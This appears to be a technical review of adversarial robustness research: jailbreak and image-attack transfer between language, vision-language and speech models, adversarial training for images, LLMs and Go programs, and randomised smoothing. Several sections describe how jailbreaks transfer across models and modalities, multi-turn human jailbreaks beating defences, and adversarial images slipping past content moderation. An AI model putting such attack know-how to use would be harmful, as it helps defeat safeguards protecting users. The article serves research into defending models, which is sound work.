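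Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, help explain why ordinary text transfers better. A language model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests differ along a particular direction, and moving a representation along that direction makes the model refuse. Ball's group generated 10,000 jailbreak strings for each of four models. The strings that transferred were mainly those that pushed the representation strongly away from refusal. How similar two requests were in meaning hardly helped predict whether a string made for one would work on the other. These results fit the distinction between data and representations, because each model encodes a string of text in its own way, and the string can push each model along its own refusal direction.

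In the last setting, Gupta's group attacked 16 vision-language models with text alone. They built each string on two of the models and tested it on the other 14. The strings worked every time on some models and never on others. They tended to work better on models that shared a language model with the attacked pair, while the vision encoder made little difference. Since the models received no images, this was another test of language models. It confirms that text jailbreaks transfer between models where image jailbreaks had failed to, but it doesn't show why the image jailbreaks failed.

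### When changes to representations and images did transfer

If unrelated encodings block transfer, these attacks should transfer between models with nearly the same encoding. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model further on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related models. Soft prompts regularly transferred between these models, often with no loss of strength.

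They compared the models' encodings using average cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity measures how closely two models' vectors for the same input point in the same direction. Its average was above 0.9 for the related models and below 0.05 for independent ones. CKA measures how closely the pattern of similarities among many inputs in one model matches the pattern in the other. It was above 0.99 for the related models, but some independent pairs also reached 0.99. CKA ignores rotations, so networks A and B would get a perfect score even though representation attacks almost never transfer between them. It therefore can't identify the kind of alignment that matters in the proof.

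The group also made a form of image attack transfer between vision-language models. They added the adversarial noise to the projector's output rather than to the picture's pixels, and tuned it against the language model alone. They conclude that image jailbreaks normally fail to transfer because each model's projector encodes pictures differently. Although the experiment helps explain why transfer fails, it isn't a realistic attack, because an outsider can upload a picture but can't directly alter the projector's output.

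The explanation is weakest in moving from this experiment to real image jailbreaks. Gupta's group treats a picture as something like a change to the language model's representation, but altering pixels changes the input, which makes it a data-space attack by the proof's own definitions. Such an attack would transfer perfectly between two vision-language models that computed the same function. Image jailbreaks usually didn't, so the models must respond to these pictures differently. The projectors may well be the reason, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The theory also has to cover fusion models, which turn pictures and words into one sequence of tokens and have no separate projector of this kind. Gupta's group didn't test any fusion models, but they cite a paper that found poor transfer there too, *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues,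 2024).

The original finding no longer fully holds for newer attacks. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes image jailbreaks built on a single model that also worked on models from other families.

Attacks that change only what a model sees transfer even more widely. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered pictures so that models described a different scene chosen by the attacker. They built the attack using open vision encoders, without querying the target models. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. The average was 11.6 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method they tested. The same technique also got unsafe pictures past content moderation.

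Making a model see a market that isn't there is probably easier than making it answer any harmful request, since the attacker doesn't have to overcome its training to refuse. Gupta and colleagues had already noted that the image attacks that transferred in earlier work tended to have narrower aims, such as one particular wrong answer, or to use pictures with recognisable content. They did not know which difference was decisive. They also mention a hypothesis that the representations of large models become more alike as the models grow. If that is right, the protection from incompatible encodings may be temporary. Nie and colleagues found considerable similarity between their open encoders and two open vision-language models, but they measured it with CKA, which can't show whether the models' representations are rotated relative to each other.

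### One shared space for six kinds of input

A model that accepts several kinds of input allows a more direct test of whether weaknesses cross domains. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, attacked three such models, ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind. Each has encoders that place different kinds of input in one shared space, so the sound of barking is near pictures of dogs. To classify an input, the model picks the class whose fixed reference point best matches the input's position.

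UniBind handles the most kinds of input, including point clouds, which describe a solid shape as a set of points, and recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness. The table shows UniBind's accuracy before and after one version of the repair that Liao's group proposes.

| Input to UniBind | Original, clean | Original, attacked at 2/255 | Original, attacked at 8/255 | Repaired, clean | Repaired, attacked at 8/255 |
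|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 82.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 63.8% | 4.7% |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3% | 20.3% | 12.5% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Event camera | 12.7% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 14.1% | 10.8% |
| Point clouds | 71.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 61.5% |
| Thermal images | 72.9% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Sound | 70.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 40.1% | 48.3% |

Point clouds were the weakest, with no correct answers under the smallest attack. At 2/255, UniBind lost about 95% of its accuracy on photographs and 89% on sound, so Liao and colleagues' own results don't really support their claim that sound and other non-visual inputs are especially vulnerable. Video held up best in UniBind, but in LanguageBind the same attack cut accuracy on the same set of clips from 71.5% to 0.4%. How vulnerable an input is seems to depend as much on the encoder as on the kind of input.

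The rows are also harder to compare than they look, because a change of 2/255 to a point's position or a sound wave may be easier or harder to notice than the same change to a pixel. The results do show that putting several kinds of input into one space doesn't make any of them robust.

The repair, which Liao's group calls calibration, leaves the encoders and reference points unchanged and adds a small network after each encoder. This network first learns to reproduce the encoder's output on clean inputs, so it starts out changing almost nothing. It is then trained on attacked inputs. The group tried three goals for this second stage: moving the attacked output back to where the clean one was, matching it to the correct reference point, or drawing inputs of the same class together and pushing other classes away. Each kind of input gets its own small network, so engineers adapt the same method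 to each domain.

The repaired columns in the table come from the version that matches outputs to reference points. This version had the largest gains but lost a lot of accuracy on clean photographs, point clouds and sound. The version that groups inputs by class kept accuracy on clean photographs at about 83%, but raised accuracy on photographs attacked at 2/255 only from 4.0% to 14.5%.

Some of the gains are implausible. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can always choose to change nothing, so accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy. But the repaired model scored 61.5% on attacked point clouds and 31.0% on clean ones, and its accuracy on point clouds rose as the attacks got larger. The most likely explanation is that the test attacks targeted only the original encoder, and the added network had learned to recognise traces of those attacks. An adaptive attack on the whole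 repaired model might remove much of the benefit.

A weakness in a shared space also affects any system that uses it. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) studied pictures altered so that ImageBind placed them near an unrelated text the attacker chose. When an image generator used ImageBind's output, 62% of the pictures it produced matched the attacker's text, although nobody had attacked the generator itself.

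### Jailbreaks that pass from text to speech

Omni-models are language models trained to handle text, sound and other inputs together. Their developers want a spoken question to get the same answer as a typed one, so they train the model to represent the two alike. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a spoken jailbreak should therefore work about as well as a typed one.

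They turn this into a formula. For any given representation, the model has some probability of producing an unsafe answer. If speech and text lead to nearly the same mix of representations, the average probability must be nearly the same for both. Let δ be an upper limit on how far the two mixes differ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Then

|P(unsafe, speech) − P(unsafe, text)| ≤ √(δ/2).

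The formula follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. The same argument works for any average score between 0 and 1, which is what Chen's group measured. They applied three existing text jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests and converted the results to speech with a text-to-speech program. They also estimated δ for two of their five models. The table gives the results for one of these, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The scores rate how fully its answers complied with the requests.

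| Jailbreak method | Estimated δ | Score when typed | Score when spoken | Drop | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.29 |

The limit for ReNeLLM is above 1, which makes it useless, because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The formula stops being informative once δ reaches 2, and Chen and colleagues treat that value as the line between jailbreaks that transfer and jailbreaks that don't. But the line comes from using Pinsker's inequality. Another standard inequality gives a limit of √(1 − e^(−δ)), which stays below 1 however large δ becomes. The scores don't show a sharp line either, since AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM fall on opposite sides of it but their scores dropped by almost the same amount when the jailbreaks were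 spoken.

Even a small δ allows speech and text to differ a lot. To guarantee a difference of no more than one percentage point, δ would have to be at most 0.0002, a hundredth of the value for PAP. The real values may also be larger than the estimates, because Chen's group compressed each representation to 15 numbers before comparing speech with text, and compression can hide differences but can't create them.

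The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. Averaged over the five models, PAP scored 0.82 when typed and 0.70 when spoken, while the best attacks designed for audio scored 0.62. ReNeLLM fell from 0.71 typed to 0.45 spoken, probably because it depends on punctuation and layout that get lost when a program reads the text aloud. On one model, InteractiveOmni, all three methods lost more than half their effectiveness, and the estimates of δ were all above 3. Jailbreaks that worked on Qwen3-Omni also transferred to the other four models, where PAP averaged 0.83 typed and 0.71 spoken.

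The same formula also applies to defences. If a model rarely gives unsafe answers to typed jailbreaks and represents the spoken versions similarly, it can't give unsafe answers to those much more often. But the guarantee is again loose. If typed jailbreaks succeed 2% of the time, the formula allows spoken ones to succeed up to 12% of the time when δ is 0.02, and up to 35% when it is 0.22. Chen's group did not test a defence this way, but they found that plain harmful requests scored only 0.04 when typed and 0.05 when spoken, so the models' refusals worked in both forms. Refusals learned from text may have carried over to speech, or the developers may also have trained the models to refuse spoken requests.

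The argument covers only speech and text that have the same content. An attacker who adds noise to the sound signal can push the representation away from anything the matching text would produce, and then neither the formula nor a defence learned from text is guaranteed to work. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks on models that take sound, video and text, aiming to cause wrong answers rather than to jailbreak the models. With full access to VideoLLaMA2, they found a single sound pattern that made the model fail on 96% of the questions it had previously answered correctly in one set.

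On the group's own signal-to-noise measure, that pattern was about four times as powerful as the original sound. Hussain and colleagues also report that their attacks hardly transfer to other models, but they tested this with a weaker attack that succeeded only 10.3% of the time on VideoLLaMA2 itself. Its success rates of 4.6% and 3.6% on two Qwen models are therefore weak evidence of whether a strong attack would transfer.

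Some evidence suggests that a defence trained on text can also work against altered images. Rando and colleagues built image jailbreaks for the Chameleon fusion models that drew out harmful information for 72.5% of requests. They then tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when they are leading to harmful output. The defence was trained only on text attacks, but it also worked well against the image jailbreaks. This goes beyond what the formula guarantees, but the result covers only one family of models.

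### What transfer can prove about a common cause

An attack's failure to transfer between models is weak evidence against a common cause. Schaeffer's group used altered pictures to jailbreak every vision-language model they attacked directly, though each model needed its own picture. In the extreme case, networks A and B compute the same function and have exactly the same weaknesses, yet a change tuned to A's representation does almost nothing to B.

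Successful transfer can also mislead about how much two models share. In Wang and Ge's benchmark, a better attack raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 84.6% with no change to either network, so the rate depends on the attacker's method as well as on what the models share. It also depends on how well the target resists. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks made on Llama 3.2, the harder model to break, worked better on Qwen than those made on Qwen did on Llama. Two models may also share attacks only because they learned from similar data, as in the superposition experiments.

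When an attack works on more than one kind of input to the same model, the most natural explanation is that those inputs pass through a shared component. Typed and spoken requests, for example, reach the same language model, and a jailbreak that works in one form will often work in the other. This kind of transfer doesn't show whether a speech recogniser and a Go program, which have no parts in common, fail for the same reason.

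It does suggest where to put a defence. Protecting the shared language model may cover text, speech and pictures together, as it seems to have done for Chameleon, but the separate encoders still need protection against changes to the raw signal. A flaw in the shared defence would then expose every input at once, and separate models with similar defences can also fail together.

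## Adversarial training in images, language and the game of Go

Researchers can use adversarial training without knowing why models fail. They need only a way to generate attacks and a way to measure the damage, so they have tried it in domains with little else in common. It has worked best on images, where a computer can generate a strong attack in a few quick steps.

### One training step on an image

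Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the network, whose adjustable weights are θ. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of those changes. The inner maximum finds the allowed change that most increases the loss on each picture, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change that shifts each pixel value by at most 8/255.

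Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson's group used ten steps of 2/255 each. If one of the numbers in a picture is 120 out of 255, the attack first shifts it at random, say to 123. At each step, it then calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would increase the loss, and moves them all at once by 2 in the direction that would. If that direction is always up for this number, it goes to 125 and then to 127. The next step would take it to 129, which is over the limit of 128, so the attack sets it to 128.

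After ten steps, the trainer shows the network the altered picture, calculates how each weight contributed to the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The trainer then attacks the next pictures using the adjusted network, so the attacks keep up with the defence. Bartoldson's group used a loss with two parts. One part measures mistakes on the clean picture. The other penalises the network for answering differently when the picture has been attacked, and they weighted it five times as heavily. A larger weight on this second part favours robustness over ordinary accuracy.

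The ten attack steps make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

### Image records and what they cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Its best CIFAR-10 result under attack comes from Bartoldson's group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) set the ImageNet record in the table with AdvXL, the method they describe in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

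| Pictures and budget | Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best result before AdvXL | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL, January 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

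These accuracies were measured against particular attacks, so a better attack can only lower them. MeanSparse, a filter that other researchers added to the Bartoldson network, scored 75.28% on the standard test and seemed to set a new record. An attack adapted to the filter cut its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without the filter. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

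AdvXL reached its score mainly through scale. The network has about a billion parameters and processed more than five billion training samples. To reduce the computing needed, the group did most of the training on pictures shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with only two attack steps for each. A short final stage used larger pictures and three attack steps. Training still took about 15 times as much computing as it had for the previous record-holder. The group estimates that full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken more than 300 times as much.

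Scaling alone probably won't make image classifiers fully robust to attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on artificial pictures, varying the number and quality of the pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however large the network or the dataset. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors of the time. Their best network, trained on 300 million artificial pictures, took a little over 10²¹. The forecast deserves some scepticism because it extends the trend about a billionfold, and a better training method would change it.

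They then took attacked pictures that had fooled their best network and showed them to people. They estimate that people would also get only about 90% of attacked pictures right. On such small pictures, a change of 8/255 sometimes makes a horse stop looking like a horse, and the benchmark still counts "horse" as the correct answer. The study was small, but it exposes a flaw in the budget. S should contain only changes that leave the correct answer alone, but at this size it apparently also contains some that change it.

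Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, robust networks at a budget of 8/255 were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of exactly the same design, where published scores for these existed. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures with 100 classes. These averages are rough because the ordinary scores come from many different training recipes.

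Bunzel also gives a larger gap of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, using the nearest available design where no exact match existed. That figure is probably too high, because the comparison score for the most robust CIFAR-100 network works out at 95.34%, the same score Bunzel lists elsewhere for the substitute design on the much easier CIFAR-10.

The fragile-feature explanation predicts this loss of accuracy, because a network that learns to ignore fragile patterns gives up some useful evidence. The size of the loss depends on the training. One robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison did slightly better on clean pictures than its ordinary counterpart. AdvXL, which isn't among the 186, beat the previous record on both clean and attacked pictures, but it also had far more training data.

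### Training against attacks that no one could type

Projected gradient descent changes an input in small steps, which text doesn't allow because it is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A trainer can calculate the direction in which changing the embedding would do the most harm, but the changed embedding usually doesn't match any token. Programs that search for jailbreak strings therefore have to try many real tokens, one replacement after another. This is slow even for a single attack, and adversarial training constantly needs new ones.

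The usual shortcut is to stop requiring that the attack be text. In continuous adversarial training, the trainer adds the change directly to the embeddings:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(e(x) + δ), y) ].

Here e(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x, y is the refusal the trainer wants, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Everything in this formula can change in small steps, so the trainer can use almost the same procedure as for images. Latent adversarial training adds δ to the activations further inside the model, which are the numbers one layer passes to the next. These already partly represent the request's meaning, so a small change there might stand in for many different wordings.

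Researchers hope that a model that resists these artificial attacks will also resist attacks made of real text. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) by training five language models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, against changes to embeddings. The models became much more resistant to three kinds of text jailbreak. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues changed a model's activations to push it towards a particular harmful answer, and trained it to refuse anyway. Their models resisted jailbreaks better than R2D2, a model trained against searched strings of real tokens, and the training took far less computing.

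Both groups relied mainly on automated attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, instead used experienced human attackers, who could spread an attack over several messages. These attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests in a standard set. Automated attacks that used a single message had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences, which included latent adversarial training.

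This gap isn't surprising, given what the formula covers. A limit on ‖δ‖ defines a ball around the embeddings or activations of one request. The ball contains many points that no text could produce, so some of the training goes into resisting impossible attacks. A long conversation that gradually leads up to the request may put the model in a state far outside the ball. A person can judge what a limit of 4/255 means by looking at a photograph, but nobody knows which rewordings a given ε covers in a language model.

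Models that also take images give the trainer a continuous input that a real attacker can use. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to CLIP, which places images and captions in one shared space and supplies the vision encoder for many vision-language models. Adversarial training often multiplies the computing needed by five to ten. Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, avoided most of this extra computation by briefly retraining a finished CLIP on ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* instead trains its version, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start, using about a billion images from the web.

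The table gives accuracy for the more robust versions of TeCoA and FARE. Only those two models were trained specifically on ImageNet. ImageNet-A is a separate collection of unusually difficult photographs.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | ImageNet-A, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% |
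| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% |

The brief retraining greatly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, and ΔCLIP avoided much of that drop. But the group's claim that robustness came with little or no loss of performance is too generous, since ΔCLIP is 31 points behind the original on ImageNet-A. It is well ahead on some other sets, such as sketches. ΔCLIP is also a larger network trained on different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. That would require a comparison with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same pictures.

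The group then connected ΔCLIP to a language model and also trained the combination adversarially. In this second stage, the attacker alters the picture to make the model predict a wrong next word, and the trainer teaches it to predict the right one. This increased robustness further. When the group used an ordinary CLIP encoder instead, the model collapsed during training, so the second stage seems to need an encoder that is already fairly robust.

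### Three attempts to harden a Go program

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* why Go should be easier to defend than images or language. Go programs already play far better than people, so weak play overall can't explain their failures. An attacker has a limited number of legal moves each turn. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a program shouldn't have to play worse overall to resist attacks. The defenders also had a specific weakness to repair, the large rings of stones that Wang and colleagues exploited. KataGo treats such a ring as safe until the attacker captures it, a mistake that people easily learn to avoid.

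The rules of Go also define S, since the attacker may play any legal sequence of moves. A badly chosen budget therefore can't be the reason if adversarial training fails in Go.

KataGo's developer tried the first defence. KataGo learns by playing games against itself. From December 2022, 0.08% of these games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions that occur in the ring attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it, with the same partial access to the network that Wang's group had used.

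For the second defence, Tseng's group ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Attack games made up 18% of KataGo's training, far more than its developer had used.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng's group therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

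New attackers beat all three. The table gives the defender's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo needs about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
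| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

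All the other attacks in the table use rings, which differ in size, position, and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, since the same precaution works against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise the particular rings it met in training without learning the general idea. The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. It even lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never played against it. Tseng's group suspects self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself has little reason to explore strange positions. At about the same time, other researchers found that a mixture of the two designs handled ring positions better but still made mistakes.

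The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker, which took less than 5% as much computing to train as the defender, won 81% of its games when the defender had 512 visits. It won only 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits, and further training barely helped. The last attacker in the series kept winning at high search, but training it took 26% as much computing as training the defender. Wang and colleagues' original attack took less than 14% as much computing to train as KataGo.

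In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Ten quick steps can produce a strong attack on an image model, but attacking a Go program requires training an opponent to play. The defenders therefore trained against only nine attackers, all developed from the same original. Adversarial training can reduce only the harm that its search for attacks finds, and here the search found very little of the possible harm.

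Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks more efficiently, perhaps by changing the program's activations, as latent adversarial training does for language models. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning during an attack. *Auto-ART* describes a similar proposal that defences in general should adapt to new types of attack as they appear.

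### Choosing the attacks in advance

In each of these domains, the defender has to decide which attacks to generate before training, and the attacker chooses an attack afterwards. A poor choice by the defender can make a model worse, as an example from malware detection shows. Suppose a detector checks an app for a list of features, such as permission to send text messages, and training lets a simulated attacker change any ten of them. The simulated attacker will soon remove the permission to send messages, because the detector relies on it. But a real attacker couldn't remove it from an app that steals money by sending messages, so the training makes the detector rely less on some of its best evidence.

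The same limit can also be too strict. A real attacker might copy a large piece of a harmless app into the harmful one, adding hundreds of features instead of ten without changing what the program does. Adversarial training would then have made the detector less accurate and left it easy to evade. Malware researchers therefore define the attacker's options as edits to a working file. These attacks take longer to generate because the trainer has to build each altered program and make sure it still runs.

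In *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues compared training on unrealistic attacks with training on realistic ones in text classification, malware detection and the detection of networks of hijacked computers. In some cases, training on unrealistic attacks protected a model against realistic attacks as well as training on realistic ones did. In others, it hardly helped. A defender would have to test with realistic attacks to find out which is true.

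Even on images, an attacker can measure the size of a change in more than one way, and a network can be robust to one kind of change and not to the others. The budget of 4/255 limits the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm is the sum of their absolute sizes. An l2 budget of 2 lets an attacker change four numbers across their whole range, from 0 to 1, since √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. An l1 budget of 75 allows the same for 75 numbers. Both attacks are far outside an l∞ budget of 4/255. But changing all 150,528 numbers in a picture by 4/255 gives an l2 norm of about 6.1 and an l1 norm of about 2,361, far outside the other two budgets.

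AdvXL trained only against l∞ attacks, but its robustness partly carried over to other types. It classified 70.4% of pictures correctly under l2 attacks with a budget of 2, and 46.7% under l1 attacks with a budget of 75. The best earlier networks trained the same way reached 56.2% and 33.8%. An attacker who can choose the type of attack will use whichever works best on each picture, so the fairest measure is union robustness, the share of pictures that survive every type. AdvXL's union robustness across these three types can't exceed 46.7%, its accuracy under l1 attacks.

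Training on several types of perturbation at once is the obvious answer, but the gains so far are modest. *Generalist++* (2025) presents a method meant to reduce the conflict between l∞ robustness, l2 robustness and ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, the method raised union robustness by 0.95 percentage points and ordinary accuracy from 68.46% to 68.70%. The l2 budget was 64/255 (about 0.25), about an eighth of the budget in the AdvXL test.

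When a model takes several kinds of input, its trainers must also choose which ones to attack. The ΔCLIP group attacked only images and left the text encoder unchanged, so their training gave no direct protection against a typed jailbreak. Hardening one input can in principle weaken another. For example, a vehicle might estimate the distance to an obstacle by averaging the readings of a camera and a laser sensor, each with a weight of 0.5. If its trainer attacks only the camera, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to rely more on the laser, perhaps with weights of 0.1 for the camera and 0.9 for the laser. An attack on the camera then does a fifth as much harm as before, but an attack on the laser does 1.8 times as much.

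Large networks combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so the effect could be smaller or larger than in this example. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists the fragility of combining several senses as an overlooked problem in the field. To avoid shifting the weakness from one sensor to the other, a trainer could attack both during training, separately and together. With six kinds of input, there would be 63 combinations to attack.

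## Randomised smoothing: a guarantee moved from images to text

Unlike adversarial training, a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. For large networks, the most practical certified defence so far is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer, without needing access to the network's internals. Researchers developed it for images and then had to decide what would count as noise in text.

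### A vote among noisy pictures

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work builds on. To classify a picture, the defender makes many copies and adds a separate random amount to every number in each copy. The amounts come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label wins. Suppose the classifier gives the winning label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then no change to the picture with a Euclidean length (l2 norm) below

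R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.326. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5, and the winning label has a probability of at least 0.99, the radius is

0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

An attacker with that budget could change one number across its whole range, or 1,000 numbers by about 9 out of 255 each.

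The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the picture after an attacker changes it. Because the clouds overlap, a classifier that nearly always answered "cat" in the old cloud can't answer "dog" everywhere in the new one. In the worst case, all its mistakes lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the cloud. After a change of length s, the probability of "cat" is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), where p_A is the original probability of "cat", σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. With σ = 0.5 and a starting probability of 99%, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 91%. A change of length 1.16 can bring it down to 50%, where the majority vote may change.

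This argument uses only the probabilities of the labels, so it holds for any classifier, however large or poorly understood. Enlarging the radius requires knowing more about the classifier, because for any change larger than the radius, some classifier with the same probabilities would output a different label.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen's group estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability. If the classifier labels 99,100 of those 100,000 copies "cat", the true probability is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, so the certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while a prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds.

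The noise also lowers accuracy, even though the group trained its classifiers on noisy pictures. At a radius of 0.5, its best ImageNet classifier gave certified correct answers for 49% of pictures, and at a radius of 3 the figure was 12%. The larger radius needed four times as much noise, which cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Others clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a program that removes noise, before classifying it.

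A certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, which is useful only if the answer was right. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary smoothing on handwritten digits and found an average certified radius of 0.37, counting wrong answers as zero. It then tested coloured digits, whose colours went with certain labels during training and with the opposite labels in the test. The average radius fell to 0.07 and accuracy fell from 72% to 21% because the classifier had learned to rely on colour, although the proof was still sound.

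### Why a large picture gets a small guarantee per pixel

A Euclidean radius of 1.16 sounds generous, but the usual budget for images lets an attacker change all 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture. If each changes by the same amount, the total length is that amount times √150,528, or about 388. The guarantee for each number is therefore

1.16 / 388 ≈ 0.0030, or about 0.76/255.

The defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6 to certify the common budget of 4/255 (a length of about 6.1) with a winning probability of 0.99. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise this strong would leave hardly anything of the picture.

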